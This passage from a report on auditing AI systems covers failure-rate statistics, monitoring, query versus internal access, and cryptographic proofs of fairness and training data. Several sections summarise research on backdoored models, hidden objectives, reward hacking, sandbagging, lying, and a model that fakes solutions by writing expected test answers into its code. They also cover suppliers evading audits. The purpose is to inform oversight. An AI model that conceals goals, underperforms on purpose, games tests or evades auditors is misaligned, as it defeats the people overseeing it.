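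Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, analysed the state courts' rules and guidance on AI and compared their requirements with the available research. He distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent the tool never mentioned. A reviewer can look up a cited case to see whether it exists, but has to redo the research to discover an omission.

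An auditor can draw 300 filings at random from those a tool has drafted, have lawyers grade them and calculate a failure rate with a margin of error. Williams argues that standard statistical methods do not apply because each generated document is unique and a judgement about one does not carry over to others, but doctors measure how often a treatment works even though each patient is unique. Williams is right that the rate does not show whether a particular filing is sound, and that grading 300 would take lawyers a lot of work.

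Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. A model that gets a question wrong on 10% of attempts will usually pass a single test, and has a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. An auditor who can grade only 1,000 answers will get a better estimate of the failure rate across all use by asking 1,000 different questions once than by asking 100 questions ten times. Repeating questions is useful for finding which ones get unstable answers.

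Because expert graders are expensive, evaluators increasingly use other models to grade outputs. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether five models could catch errors inserted into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right, was 55.0%. If both figures come from the same overall counts, about 59% of its flags were false alarms.

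If the grader misses some failures, the 3/n limit on the failure rate is too low. When the grader catches a share r of failures, a test reveals one with probability p × r, where p is the failure rate, so the limit after n tests with no flagged failures rises to 3/(n × r). With r = 0.844, the limit after 3,000 such tests is about 0.12%, or 52 failures a year in 44,000 cases.

False alarms distort a measured failure rate more when real failures are rare. *Introducing NewsBench*, from Forum AI, a company that tests chatbots on news, reports that its AI judges reached 86% agreement with its experts' consensus. About 30% of the chatbots' answers contained at least one factual error. If a grader misjudged 14% of good answers and 14% of bad ones, a chatbot that failed 1% of the time would appear to fail almost 15% of the time. The auditor can correct for this by having experts regrade a random sample,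 but needs a very large sample to distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

### Whether measured failure rates are lower bounds

Williams argues that failure rates measured from outputs alone are lower bounds on the real rates, because some kinds of failure can be detected only by examining the model's internals. Users of commercial legal tools can see only the outputs, so an evaluator with the same access will miss those failures and overstate the tools' reliability. An earlier study found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17–33% of queries. On this view, those figures would be minimums.

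The argument holds for failures that graders overlook, such as a missing precedent. It also holds if a right answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as a failure, because the output looks fine. But if reliability means the rate of acceptable outputs, such an answer is a success. A random sample of real outputs, graded without error, then gives an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low.

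Grading errors can also raise the measured failure rate. Ovcharov's early database produced a rate many times too high from outputs alone. A measured rate is therefore a lower bound only if the graders never reject a good output, the test cases are no harder than real ones and the auditor allows for chance. Williams's warning is most useful when a test has found no failures, because the graders may have overlooked some.

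### Monitoring real cases

After deployment, an agency can regularly sample cases from its outcome records and have people check them. These cases come from actual use, so the agency doesn't have to guess what real inputs will look like. Monitoring also covers versions of the system and circumstances that did not exist when the agency ran its tests. At the time of the Ontario audit, the ministry had no plan to monitor its identity checks for bias once they were in use.

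Suppose an update raises a system's failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. The agency using it handles 44,000 cases a year, checks 100 random cases a week, and investigates if it finds at least three failures in four weeks. If the checkers recognise every failure, the agency has about a 76% chance of starting an investigation within the first four full weeks after the update. Without the update, the chance of a false alarm in any four weeks would be below 1%. But in the four weeks after the update, about 34 cases would go wrong, and the checkers would see only about four of them. Monitoring can limit the damage from a bad update, but a test before release might have prevented these failures.

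The checks have to be good as well as numerous. Canada's tax agency reviewed more than 132,000 calls to its human staff in 2024–25, up from almost 20,000 the year before. Auditors examined a sample of the agency's reviews of business-tax calls. The agency's reviewers had rated every call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors rated 90% accurate and only 50% complete. An agency that monitored a chatbot this way could collect thousands of wrong ratings.

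Records of users' corrections are easier to collect, but they can mislead. If doctors accept 95% of a scribe's notes unchanged, the scribe may be very accurate or the doctors may be in a hurry. Williams makes the same point about lawyers who accept a tool's first draft. The agency can check by having an independent doctor compare a random sample of accepted notes with the recordings, if patients have agreed and the recordings still exist.

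Incident reports cannot replace a random sample. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that had counted 2,203 court cases with AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The increase does not show that the tools are getting worse, because lawyers and litigants also use them more. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. To calculate a failure rate from incident reports, an auditor needs to know how many filings people drafted with AI and how many errors the courts missed.

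Agencies should record the model's version with every case. If the checkers in the example found no failures in a year, their 5,200 cases would bring the limit down to about 0.06%, or 25 failures a year. This limit holds only if the failure rate stayed the same all year. If the supplier replaced the model in December, the agency would have only a few hundred checks of the new version, and its limit would be closer to 1%.

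## Model internals: what inspecting them adds and what it misses

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can put an upper limit on how often it fails, but still doesn't know what it would do with an unusual input that nobody tried. With the model's parameters, activations and code, the auditor may be able to work this out. At the Dutch probation service, the Inspectorate read the code of the OxRec software and found that it treated people detained for less than six months as never detained. Querying the software would not have revealed this fault because the swapped formulas cancelled it out. But OxRec is a short formula, and it is less clear how much an auditor gains by inspecting a larger model.

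### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so a finite number of queries can't support a guarantee about its behavior without further assumptions. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that change the output when the input contains a particular trigger. This argument is right about claims that a system never does something, but it is weaker for claims about how often a system fails, because an auditor who tests a random sample of real cases needs only a modest assumption to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate.

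Their second premise is that the results depend on who writes the queries. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the flaw. A system may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. But if a law defines fairness as a limit on the gap in selection rates, biased reasoning that produces no gap does not violate it. The same reasoning could still produce a gap when different people apply.

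The third premise is that an auditor with query access can't study the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may consist of a model and a filter that blocks harmful answers, and the auditor sees only their combined effect. This matters if the agency later removes the filter or the supplier replaces it.

People affected by an AI system's decision may have a right to an explanation, but varying the inputs often fails to identify what caused an output, and a language model's account of its own reasoning tends to be inaccurate. Auditors who find a fault through queries also learn little about how to correct it. The developer can train the model on the failed cases, but this may not fix the underlying problem.

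An auditor with access to a model's internals can search directly for harmful inputs by using gradients, which measure how a small change in each input would change the output. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, can reveal abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove. An auditor can also check the activations for information that the model should not be using. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' political views. If the activations contained no information about whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample conversations.

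The same reasoning applies to fairness. If nothing in a model's activations differed between two ethnic groups, its outputs could not differ between them either. But in practice, an auditor can show only that one classifier failed to tell the groups apart from the activations, and another might succeed. Even if a classifier did succeed, that would not prove discrimination, because a model can carry information it does not use.

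Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to a model's internals and development records when the public wants a high level of scrutiny. They consider this access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit, and say that every audit should disclose what access the auditor had.

### The case for query access as the minimum

Cen and Alur ask what is the least access that makes an audit meaningful. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the structure of the untrained model and the trained model. Only access to the trained model avoids the problem that the same data, procedure and structure can produce many different models. They argue that query access, the weakest form of access to the trained model, often strikes the best balance.

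Their reasons are mostly practical. A supplier that answers queries does not have to hand over its code or parameters. The auditor can use the same test on any model that takes the same kind of input, and repeat it after the supplier changes the design. Testing also takes less expertise than inspecting internals. Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor needs more than query access for New York City's hiring law, because the law concerns selection rates.

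A supplier that recognises an auditor's queries can make the system answer them differently, which undermines Cen and Alur's claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. They later list manipulation among the problems that remain. They also accept that queries do not reveal developers' intentions and that internals can be more informative about how to correct a fault.

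The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to establish and on whether the supplier is honest. Neither paper measured how much each kind of access adds.

### Access, queries and computing power compared

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how access to a model affects three audit tasks. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and gave them different levels of access. At the lowest level, a probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the raw score or probabilities behind the output, then the activations of one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing power.

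| Task and measure | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap: average error | Falls by 0.01–0.03 | Falls by 0.04–0.10 | Falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulated answers: AUC | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Rises up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely changes much |
| Lies: AUC | Rises by 0.13 with the first layer | Rises by 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | Rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

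For the first task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. Each one took five inputs, including a marker for the person's group, and made a yes-or-no decision. The researchers penalised or rewarded the gap between the groups during training to produce a wide range of fairness gaps. A probe then estimated each classifier's gap from its answers to between four and 100 queries, split evenly between the groups. Access to internals reduced the probe's error by one to three percentage points, while more queries reduced it by four to ten if the probe was reasonably large.

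This is to be expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. The main obstacle is sampling error, which more queries reduce. A real auditor can subtract one selection rate from the other, so the benefit of a larger probe probably has more to do with the method than with auditing. With 100 queries, a probe had to process 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes had only one unit per layer.

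In the second task, a dishonest developer received a query and returned the model's response to a different input. The researchers used another 1,500 small classifiers and chose each substitute input to reverse the decision at a similar level of confidence. Probes given only the decision did no better than guessing, because "yes" is a possible answer to any query. The raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input plausibly retains details that later layers have lost, so its activations are the most likely to look wrong when they come from a different input.

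How much access the auditor needs also depends on how skilfully the supplier cheats. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the level of confidence, the raw scores were suspiciously close to the cut-off, and a probe could detect the fraud almost perfectly without activations. A more careful supplier might escape detection entirely. If South's supplier answered the auditor's queries with North's model, the activations would fit the queries because North's model would have processed them. The experiment did not test this kind of substitution.

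It also made half of the responses false, whereas South's supplier could pass its audit by reversing ten answers out of 2,000. A probe that catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones would flag about eight of the ten reversed answers, along with 199 honest ones. An auditor who has the parameters could instead run each query through a copy of the model and compare the result with the supplier's answer. This would expose all ten reversals, provided the parameters belong to the model in use.

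The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each transcript contained a question about whether a statement was true and the model's reply. The model had also been instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, but these instructions were not included in the probe's input. With 3,000 transcripts and no activations, the probes reached an AUC of 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one layer of activations, they reached 0.92, so 30 times as many transcripts did not quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less.

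The activations may have been so useful because they contained traces of the hidden instructions. A probe could then score well by detecting the instruction to lie, without recognising lies in general. The researchers consider this a likely reason the probes did worse on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question after the user had stated a harmful intention. With the most transcripts and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds. The lower figure is roughly how well OxRec ranked Dutch prisoners by their risk of violent reoffending.

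In one of the new settings, where a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, probes for two of the language models did no better than guessing. On the Llama model, performance dropped least in a game whose instructions could again tell the model to lie, which fits the explanation. Training the probes on more transcripts tended to make them slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, perhaps because they adapted too closely to the original kind. An auditor who bought a lie detector with an advertised AUC of 0.99 would therefore need to know which lies its makers had tested it on.

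Goyal and colleagues caution that their three tasks do not represent all audits. Their classifiers were tiny, and real hiring tools and fraud scores may use far more inputs. They needed over a thousand classifiers with known answers to train the probes for the first two tasks, and an auditor examining a single fraud score has no such collection. The charts comparing the resources also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so the results look better than an auditor could expect from one run. The finding about fairness gaps is the most likely to carry over to other audits, because it stems from how the gap is defined.

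### Searching for a hidden objective

In these tasks, the auditor knew what to look for. Researchers use auditing games to study the harder case where the auditor does not. One group trains a model with a hidden flaw, and other teams try to identify it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The researchers had trained the model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

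This comparison can't separate the contribution of the data from that of the parameters, because the successful teams had both. Also, only one team had only query access. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams had failed by chance, there would have been a one in four chance that it was that team.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that reviewing training data exposed planted examples of a hidden political loyalty, while audits that queried the model largely failed to detect the loyalty. An oversight body that can't get a model's parameters may still gain a lot by asking for its training data.

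*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a second game, in which some models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. Query access was not enough to identify them. The game had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often any method works. Several techniques looked promising, including some that examine internals, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

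Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game many times. They gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or deferring to users who are wrong, and trained the models not to admit it. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

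When the investigator could only chat with the models, at least one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, using only the models' inputs and outputs. With these tools, another model wrote many different prompts, for example asking the audited model to continue a text or write the user's next message.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the models with the more effective training against confessing. The agent often struggled to interpret what these tools showed. In one case they correctly pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. It missed that the model was faking solutions by writing the expected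 test answers into its programs.

Some of the query tools worked by drawing out traces of the training data. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When a tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. None of the tools that used activations helped.

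An audit office could therefore get worse results from activations its staff can't interpret than from well-designed queries. But some of these query tools need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window provides. The behaviours may also have been unusually easy to find, because the researchers had planted them with narrow additional training. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the internals.

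### Parameters that nobody can yet read

An auditor who has a small model's parameters can work out exactly how it turns inputs into outputs. With OxRec's few dozen numbers, anyone can calculate any person's score and see how much each answer counts. In a larger neural network, the effect of one parameter depends on thousands or billions of others.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks with 433 to 4,801 parameters to screen requests for radiotherapy plans against four written rules. They then tested whether an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, could read these networks given only the rules and the parameters, with no data and no way to run code. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 networks with planted flaws.

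It was much less reliable at confirming that a network was sound. When no verdict was required, it cleared only two of five healthy networks. It also found only one of three hidden triggers, each of which made a network mishandle certain requests within a narrow range of volumes. Queries exposed most of the other flaws faster, and comparing about 400,000 decisions with the written rules detected every flaw. All these methods relied on rules that define the right answer. A fraud score usually has no such rules, so an auditor could not apply the same methods to it unchanged.

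Size is another obstacle. Nusrat and Nusrat cite a test with two copies of a language model, one of which researchers had trained to agree with its user. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not tell from the parameters alone which one had this training. The tested model had 270 million parameters, while the Llama model in the lie detection experiment has 70 billion. An auditor can run a model of that size, search it for harmful inputs and train probes on it, but nobody can yet read its parameters well enough to rule out a hidden flaw.

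### Backdoors that inspection cannot detect

Better tools might not remove this limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor from any auditor with realistic computing power. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that lets it work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that will get the loan approved. It can then sell this service to applicants.

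One version of the theorem applies to any model, assuming that unforgeable digital signatures exist. Even an auditor who could query both the original model and the backdoored one, but didn't have the key, would find it computationally infeasible to find a single input on which they differ.

The other version applies to an auditor who has the complete model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two fairly simple kinds of network. One uses Random Fourier Features, which transform the data with randomly chosen functions, and the other has a single hidden layer with random parameters. If certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, as the proof assumes, then no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The trainer can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while following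 the agreed procedure on the agreed data.

No one has proved the stronger version for large language models, and neither version is evidence that any supplier has planted a backdoor. But if the assumptions hold, access to internals can't guarantee that an auditor will find every backdoor in every kind of model.

Inputs that activate the backdoor almost never occur by chance, so a fairness gap or failure rate measured on random real cases remains accurate as long as nobody uses the key. But the auditor can't certify that nobody can manipulate the system. At a benefits agency, a fraudster who had paid for the right small change to their data could get a low risk score and avoid investigation. Randomly investigating some people with low scores would offer protection, because it does not depend on the model.

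### Properties that are not in the model

Even an auditor who could read every parameter would need data on the people the model scores, because the fairness gap depends on them as well as on the model. In the earlier example of vocational and university students, the gap was 12 percentage points only because group A had more vocational students, whom the system flagged more often. If half of each group were vocational students, the same model would flag 25% of each group and the gap would be zero.

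Staff can then widen a gap after the model produces its scores, as they did at DUO. Casper and colleagues say auditors should see details of deployment, because they need them to judge a system's effects on society. They also say auditors may need the training data to assess whether a developer complied with copyright law. Even then, auditors have to look for the licences in other records, because companies with and without them can end up with identical models.

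Inspecting the parameters also doesn't reveal the developers' intentions. Cen and Alur note that intent matters in assigning blame under much of US law. Suppose two developers used health care spending as a stand-in for medical need, and only one knew this would put Black patients at a disadvantage. Their models could be identical, so an investigator would need emails, minutes or testimony to tell the two cases apart.

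## Proofs about a model that stays secret

Suppliers rarely hand over a model's parameters. Goyal and colleagues note that companies fear exposing trade secrets and personal data. Cryptography can let a supplier keep the model secret while proving particular statements about it.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argued that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to make automated decisions accountable, contrary to the then dominant view among legal scholars that transparency would do so. Disclosure is not sufficient because even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do, and the code of a machine learning system contains the learning method but not the rule it learned. Even someone who understood a published rule could not tell whether the agency had used it in their case. Disclosure can also do harm, since tax cheats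 who know which entries trigger an audit can change them. Disclosure is not necessary because an agency can prove that it applied one fixed rule to everyone while keeping the rule secret.

### One decision, step by step

The proof starts with a commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The supplier publishes a short number calculated from the model and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the model from the published number, and the supplier can't later produce a different model that fits it.

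Suppose a risk score adds up weights, as OxRec does. The score gives a benefit recipient 2 points for each recent change of address and 3 for each late form, and the supplier wants to keep these weights secret.

1. The supplier commits to the weights. For each weight w, it picks a secret random number r and publishes the remainder of 2ʷ × 3ʳ after division by 23. With the random numbers 4 and 5, the published numbers are 2 (from 2² × 3⁴ = 324) and 12 (from 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944).
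2. The supplier decides a case. A recipient has moved once and sent in two forms late, so the total is 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8.
3. The supplier proves the result. It gives the auditor the total, 8, and the matching combination of the random numbers, 1 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 14.
4. The auditor checks it. Combining the two published numbers in the same way gives 2¹ × 12² = 288, which leaves a remainder of 12. The auditor then calculates 2⁸ × 3¹⁴, which also leaves 12, so the total fits the committed weights.

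With numbers this small, the supplier could use trial and error to find a random number that makes a false total fit. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method could do this in a realistic time.

The auditor never sees the weights, but the totals reveal something about them. Anyone with the answers and totals of two suitable recipients could solve for both weights. More complex proofs hide the total and show only whether it exceeded the cut-off.

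Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. A supplier can always prove a true statement by following the protocol, but has only a negligible chance of getting a false one accepted. A valid proof therefore meets the strict definition of verification if its assumptions hold. But the proved statement is often narrower than the question an oversight body wants to answer.

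A neural network needs many more steps than a sum of weights. Proof systems rewrite those steps as equations between polynomials and test each equation at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 or less agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the auditor picks at random from more than 10⁷⁰ possible points, a false equation will almost never pass. The auditor can therefore check the proof with little work, although the supplier has to do a lot to produce it.

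### One rule for everyone

To extend this to a whole agency, Kroll and colleagues propose that the agency publish three commitments per case, to the decision rule, the person's data and the outcome. The agency then proves that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives the committed outcome. Commitments alone would not be enough, because an agency could commit to nonsense or later refuse to reveal what it committed to. If the commitment to the rule is the same in every case, everyone faced the same rule. If someone challenges a decision, a court can still order the agency to reveal the rule and the data, and compare them with the commitments.

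Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity, and they caution that a consistently applied rule may still be a bad one. The Dutch probation service could have passed such a check every time with its swapped OxRec formulas. The check would have exposed the swap only if the developers had committed to the correct formula and the service had to prove that its scores came from it. Such a commitment would be more useful for a secret score, because the auditor would have something to compare the agency's installation with. It would not help if the supplier had committed to a faulty version.

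Nissewaard's program gave different outcomes for the same input. A fixed rule with no element of chance gives only one result for each input, so no one could have proved that both outcomes came from such a rule. Where chance is part of the process, as in the US lottery for diversity visas, Kroll and colleagues recommend calculating all the random choices from one recorded starting number that no interested party controls. Anyone with this number can repeat the draw.

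The proof covers only the step from data to outcome. If the agency has recorded a recipient's income wrongly, it can still prove that it calculated correctly from the wrong figure, though the recipient could notice the error if the agency opened commitment B to them. Similarly, a proof about DUO's scores would not have covered the staff's choice of whom to check.

### Proving a fairness gap

The direct way to prove a fairness gap is to run the committed model on a list of people, prove every output and then prove the difference between the groups' rates. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *FairZK* on a logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers and turns the total into a probability. Proving its outputs for a dataset of 45,222 people took 5.4 seconds on a laptop, and checking the proof took 0.3 seconds. The probation service scores about that many cases in a year. Many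 of the scores that public agencies use are this simple, so computing time is no reason to refuse a proof for them.

The direct method takes much longer for larger models. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 6,227 days for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters. They developed a faster method that does not run the model on anyone's data. The supplier instead proves that it correctly calculated a "fairness score" from the model's parameters and aggregate statistics about the two groups, such as the difference in their average incomes. Mathematically, the true gap cannot be larger than this score. A proof for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds on a laptop.

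The guarantee is too loose to be useful. A gap between two rates can't exceed 1, or 100 percentage points, but the scores of the neural networks in the experiments ranged from about 10 to more than 2,000. One network had a gap of 0.7 points and a score of 54.8, so the proof would establish only that its gap was below 5,480 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest comparing the scores of similar models. Among networks of the same design trained on the same data, the fairer ones scored lower. But the comparison fails across designs. A network with a gap of 1.4 points scored 301, while one trained on other data, with a gap of 24.9 points, scored 173.

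*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest timings for language models. The supplier commits to a model, the auditor chooses test texts, and the supplier proves how well the model predicts them. Producing a proof for a text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second. Making the commitment takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters, but the supplier does this only once for each model. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 15 minutes to prove one output of a 13-billion-parameter model.

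These times are sums of benchmarks for single operations on artificial numbers, so a complete audit could take longer. The method uses a copy of the model with parameters rounded to whole numbers. Unless the supplier serves that same copy to users, the proof concerns a slightly different model. The fairness measure Liang and colleagues describe is the difference in prediction loss between two groups' texts, so an auditor interested in selection rates would have to specify them as the quantity to prove.

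### Test data the supplier already knows

A proof about a fixed dataset establishes only how the model treats that dataset. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a supplier who knows the test data in advance can prepare a model that passes with a valid proof but behaves quite differently in use. In their experiments, models with almost no fairness gap on the audit data had a gap of nearly 100 percentage points on fresh data from the same source. Another model could pass with over 99% accuracy and get less than 30% of fresh cases right. They examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the schemes allowed public test data or did not specify when the supplier would see the data.

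Their remedy is to fix the order of events. The supplier commits to the model first, and the auditor then draws a fresh random sample of the cases the model is meant to handle. Suppose the rule allows an error rate of t. The auditor tests n cases and accepts the model if the measured error rate is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. The probability of accepting a model whose true error rate exceeds t + 2δ is at most

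2 × exp(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 test cases, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than two percentage points is below 0.1%. If the rule allows 5% errors, the auditor would accept a measured rate of up to 7% and could be confident that the true rate was no more than 9%. Narrowing the margin to one point takes 40,000 cases. The supplier learns the test cases during the audit, so the next audit needs new ones.

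At 131 seconds per text, one graphics processor would take about 15 days to produce proofs for 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each with the 13-billion-parameter model. That seems practical for a yearly audit of an important system, but not for a check after every small update.

The remedy requires trusting whoever draws the sample instead of the supplier. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) object in *OATH* that collecting test data is slow and expensive for auditors, and that a dishonest auditor could choose data to get a particular verdict. They propose measuring the gap on the system's real decisions instead.

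### The committed model and the one in use

Using real decisions also addresses a more basic weakness, which is that a supplier can commit to a fair model, prove that it is fair and then use another one. The supplier could attach a proof to every decision, but this would be slow for large models. *OATH* postpones most of the work until the audit.

A person seeking a decision, such as a loan applicant, sends their data to the supplier and receives a signed answer. Their software sends the auditor a fingerprint of the data and the answer, which reveals neither. This exchange takes about a quarter of a second. At the audit, the supplier proves the fairness gap over all recorded decisions. The auditor picks a random sample from each group, and the supplier proves that those records match the fingerprints and that the answers came from the model it committed to.

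If the supplier's cheating changes the measured gap by ε, and the auditor checks ν decisions in each group, the probability of catching the supplier is at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

South's supplier had to make a four-point gap look like three points, so ε would be 0.01. With 3,800 checks in each group, the supplier would have about a five-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection. An audit of this size took about 83 minutes for a logistic regression and would take an estimated 115 days for a network with 42.5 million parameters.

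Franzese and colleagues assume that the supplier, the auditor and the applicants do not collude, that nobody invents applicants and that applicants tell the truth about themselves. A benefits score fits this scheme less well than a loan application, because the agency submits the cases and the recipients may not know that a score exists. The agency could send the fingerprints itself, which would protect against a dishonest supplier, but a dishonest agency could leave out inconvenient cases. To guard against that, the law could require the agency to give each recipient a copy of the signed answer, which an auditor could look up among the fingerprints.

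The scheme also needs the record to include each person's group. DUO had no data on students' origin, and cryptography can't supply them. Someone would have to link the records to the national statistics office's data and prove that the link was correct.

*FairProof* (2024) gives each customer a certificate of how fair the model is for a person with their data, along with a proof that the same hidden model serves everyone. The certificate covers individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people, so it does not show how large the gap between groups is. The method is also slow, taking about four minutes per decision for a network with only 130 parameters, according to Franzese and colleagues.

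### Proving what a model trained on

Early methods for verifying training data relied on repeating part of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a developer saves snapshots of the model during training and records the data used between them. A verifier then repeats some stretches and rejects the record if the results differ too much from the snapshots. Repeating every stretch would mean training the model again, and the verifier has to see its parameters.

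In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of which data produced a model. They contributed two checks. In one, the developer commits in advance to the starting number for the random choices in training, so it can't choose them later to fit a false record. The other relies on a model's tendency to predict data unusually well for a brief period just after training on them, which helps a verifier detect whether a particular item was included. In experiments, their procedures caught all the attacks known from earlier work on this kind of proof.

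*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system that lets outsiders audit a model without seeing its training data or parameters. The developer first commits to the dataset and the finished model, and proves that training on that dataset produced the model. An outsider can then ask a question about either, such as whether the dataset contains a certain book, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. Audits cost as little as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a simple recommender system. ZKAudit does reveal the model's architecture.

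Liang and colleagues compare ZKAudit with three other systems that prove steps of training: an early one by Garg and colleagues; Kaizen; and Confidential-DPproof, which proves that the developer followed a training method designed to protect privacy.

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour to commit |
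| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per training step |
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes per training step |

At Kaizen's rate, proving 10,000 training steps would take 102 days. Large language models have at least a thousand times as many parameters, and Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step of these models' training with current techniques. They keep their own method fast by not proving training, so it can't establish which data a model was trained on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, treats proofs of training as prototypes whose longer-term goal is to verify how a model was produced.

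### A valid proof for pirated books

Even a proof of training that took little computation would not show whether the developer had permission to use the data. In the earlier example of two companies with identical models, the company with licences and the company with pirated books could both commit to their files and truthfully prove that training on them produced the model.

The proof would still close a gap in licence audits, which otherwise cover only the dataset that the supplier handed over. If the supplier proves that training on the committed dataset produced the model, and the auditor checks the licences for a random sample from that dataset, the result also covers the model's training data. However, ZKAudit lets the developer start from a public model that somebody else trained, and the proof does not cover the data used to train that model.

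If a developer removes the headers and page numbers from a novel before adding it to the dataset, it can truthfully prove that the dataset contains no exact copy. The auditor therefore has to ask about close matches, which takes more computation and a decision on how close a match must be to count.

One way to include permission in the proof is to have other people sign the data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a secret key, and the supplier could then prove that every training record has a valid signature. They propose this to prevent suppliers from inventing or duplicating records, and leave an efficient version to future research. Publishers could sign licensed books in the same way. But a signature shows only that the holder of a key approved the file. A pirate site can create a key, and UWV could have signed the website data that it had no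 right to collect. An oversight body would therefore need a list of acceptable signers and a way to check what they had the right to sign.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes a data trust, an independent organisation that would supply the training data and check that the developer used no other dataset. The oversight body could then audit the licences held by one trust instead of those held by many developers, but it would depend on the trust to license the data correctly.

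### Hardware that signs what it ran

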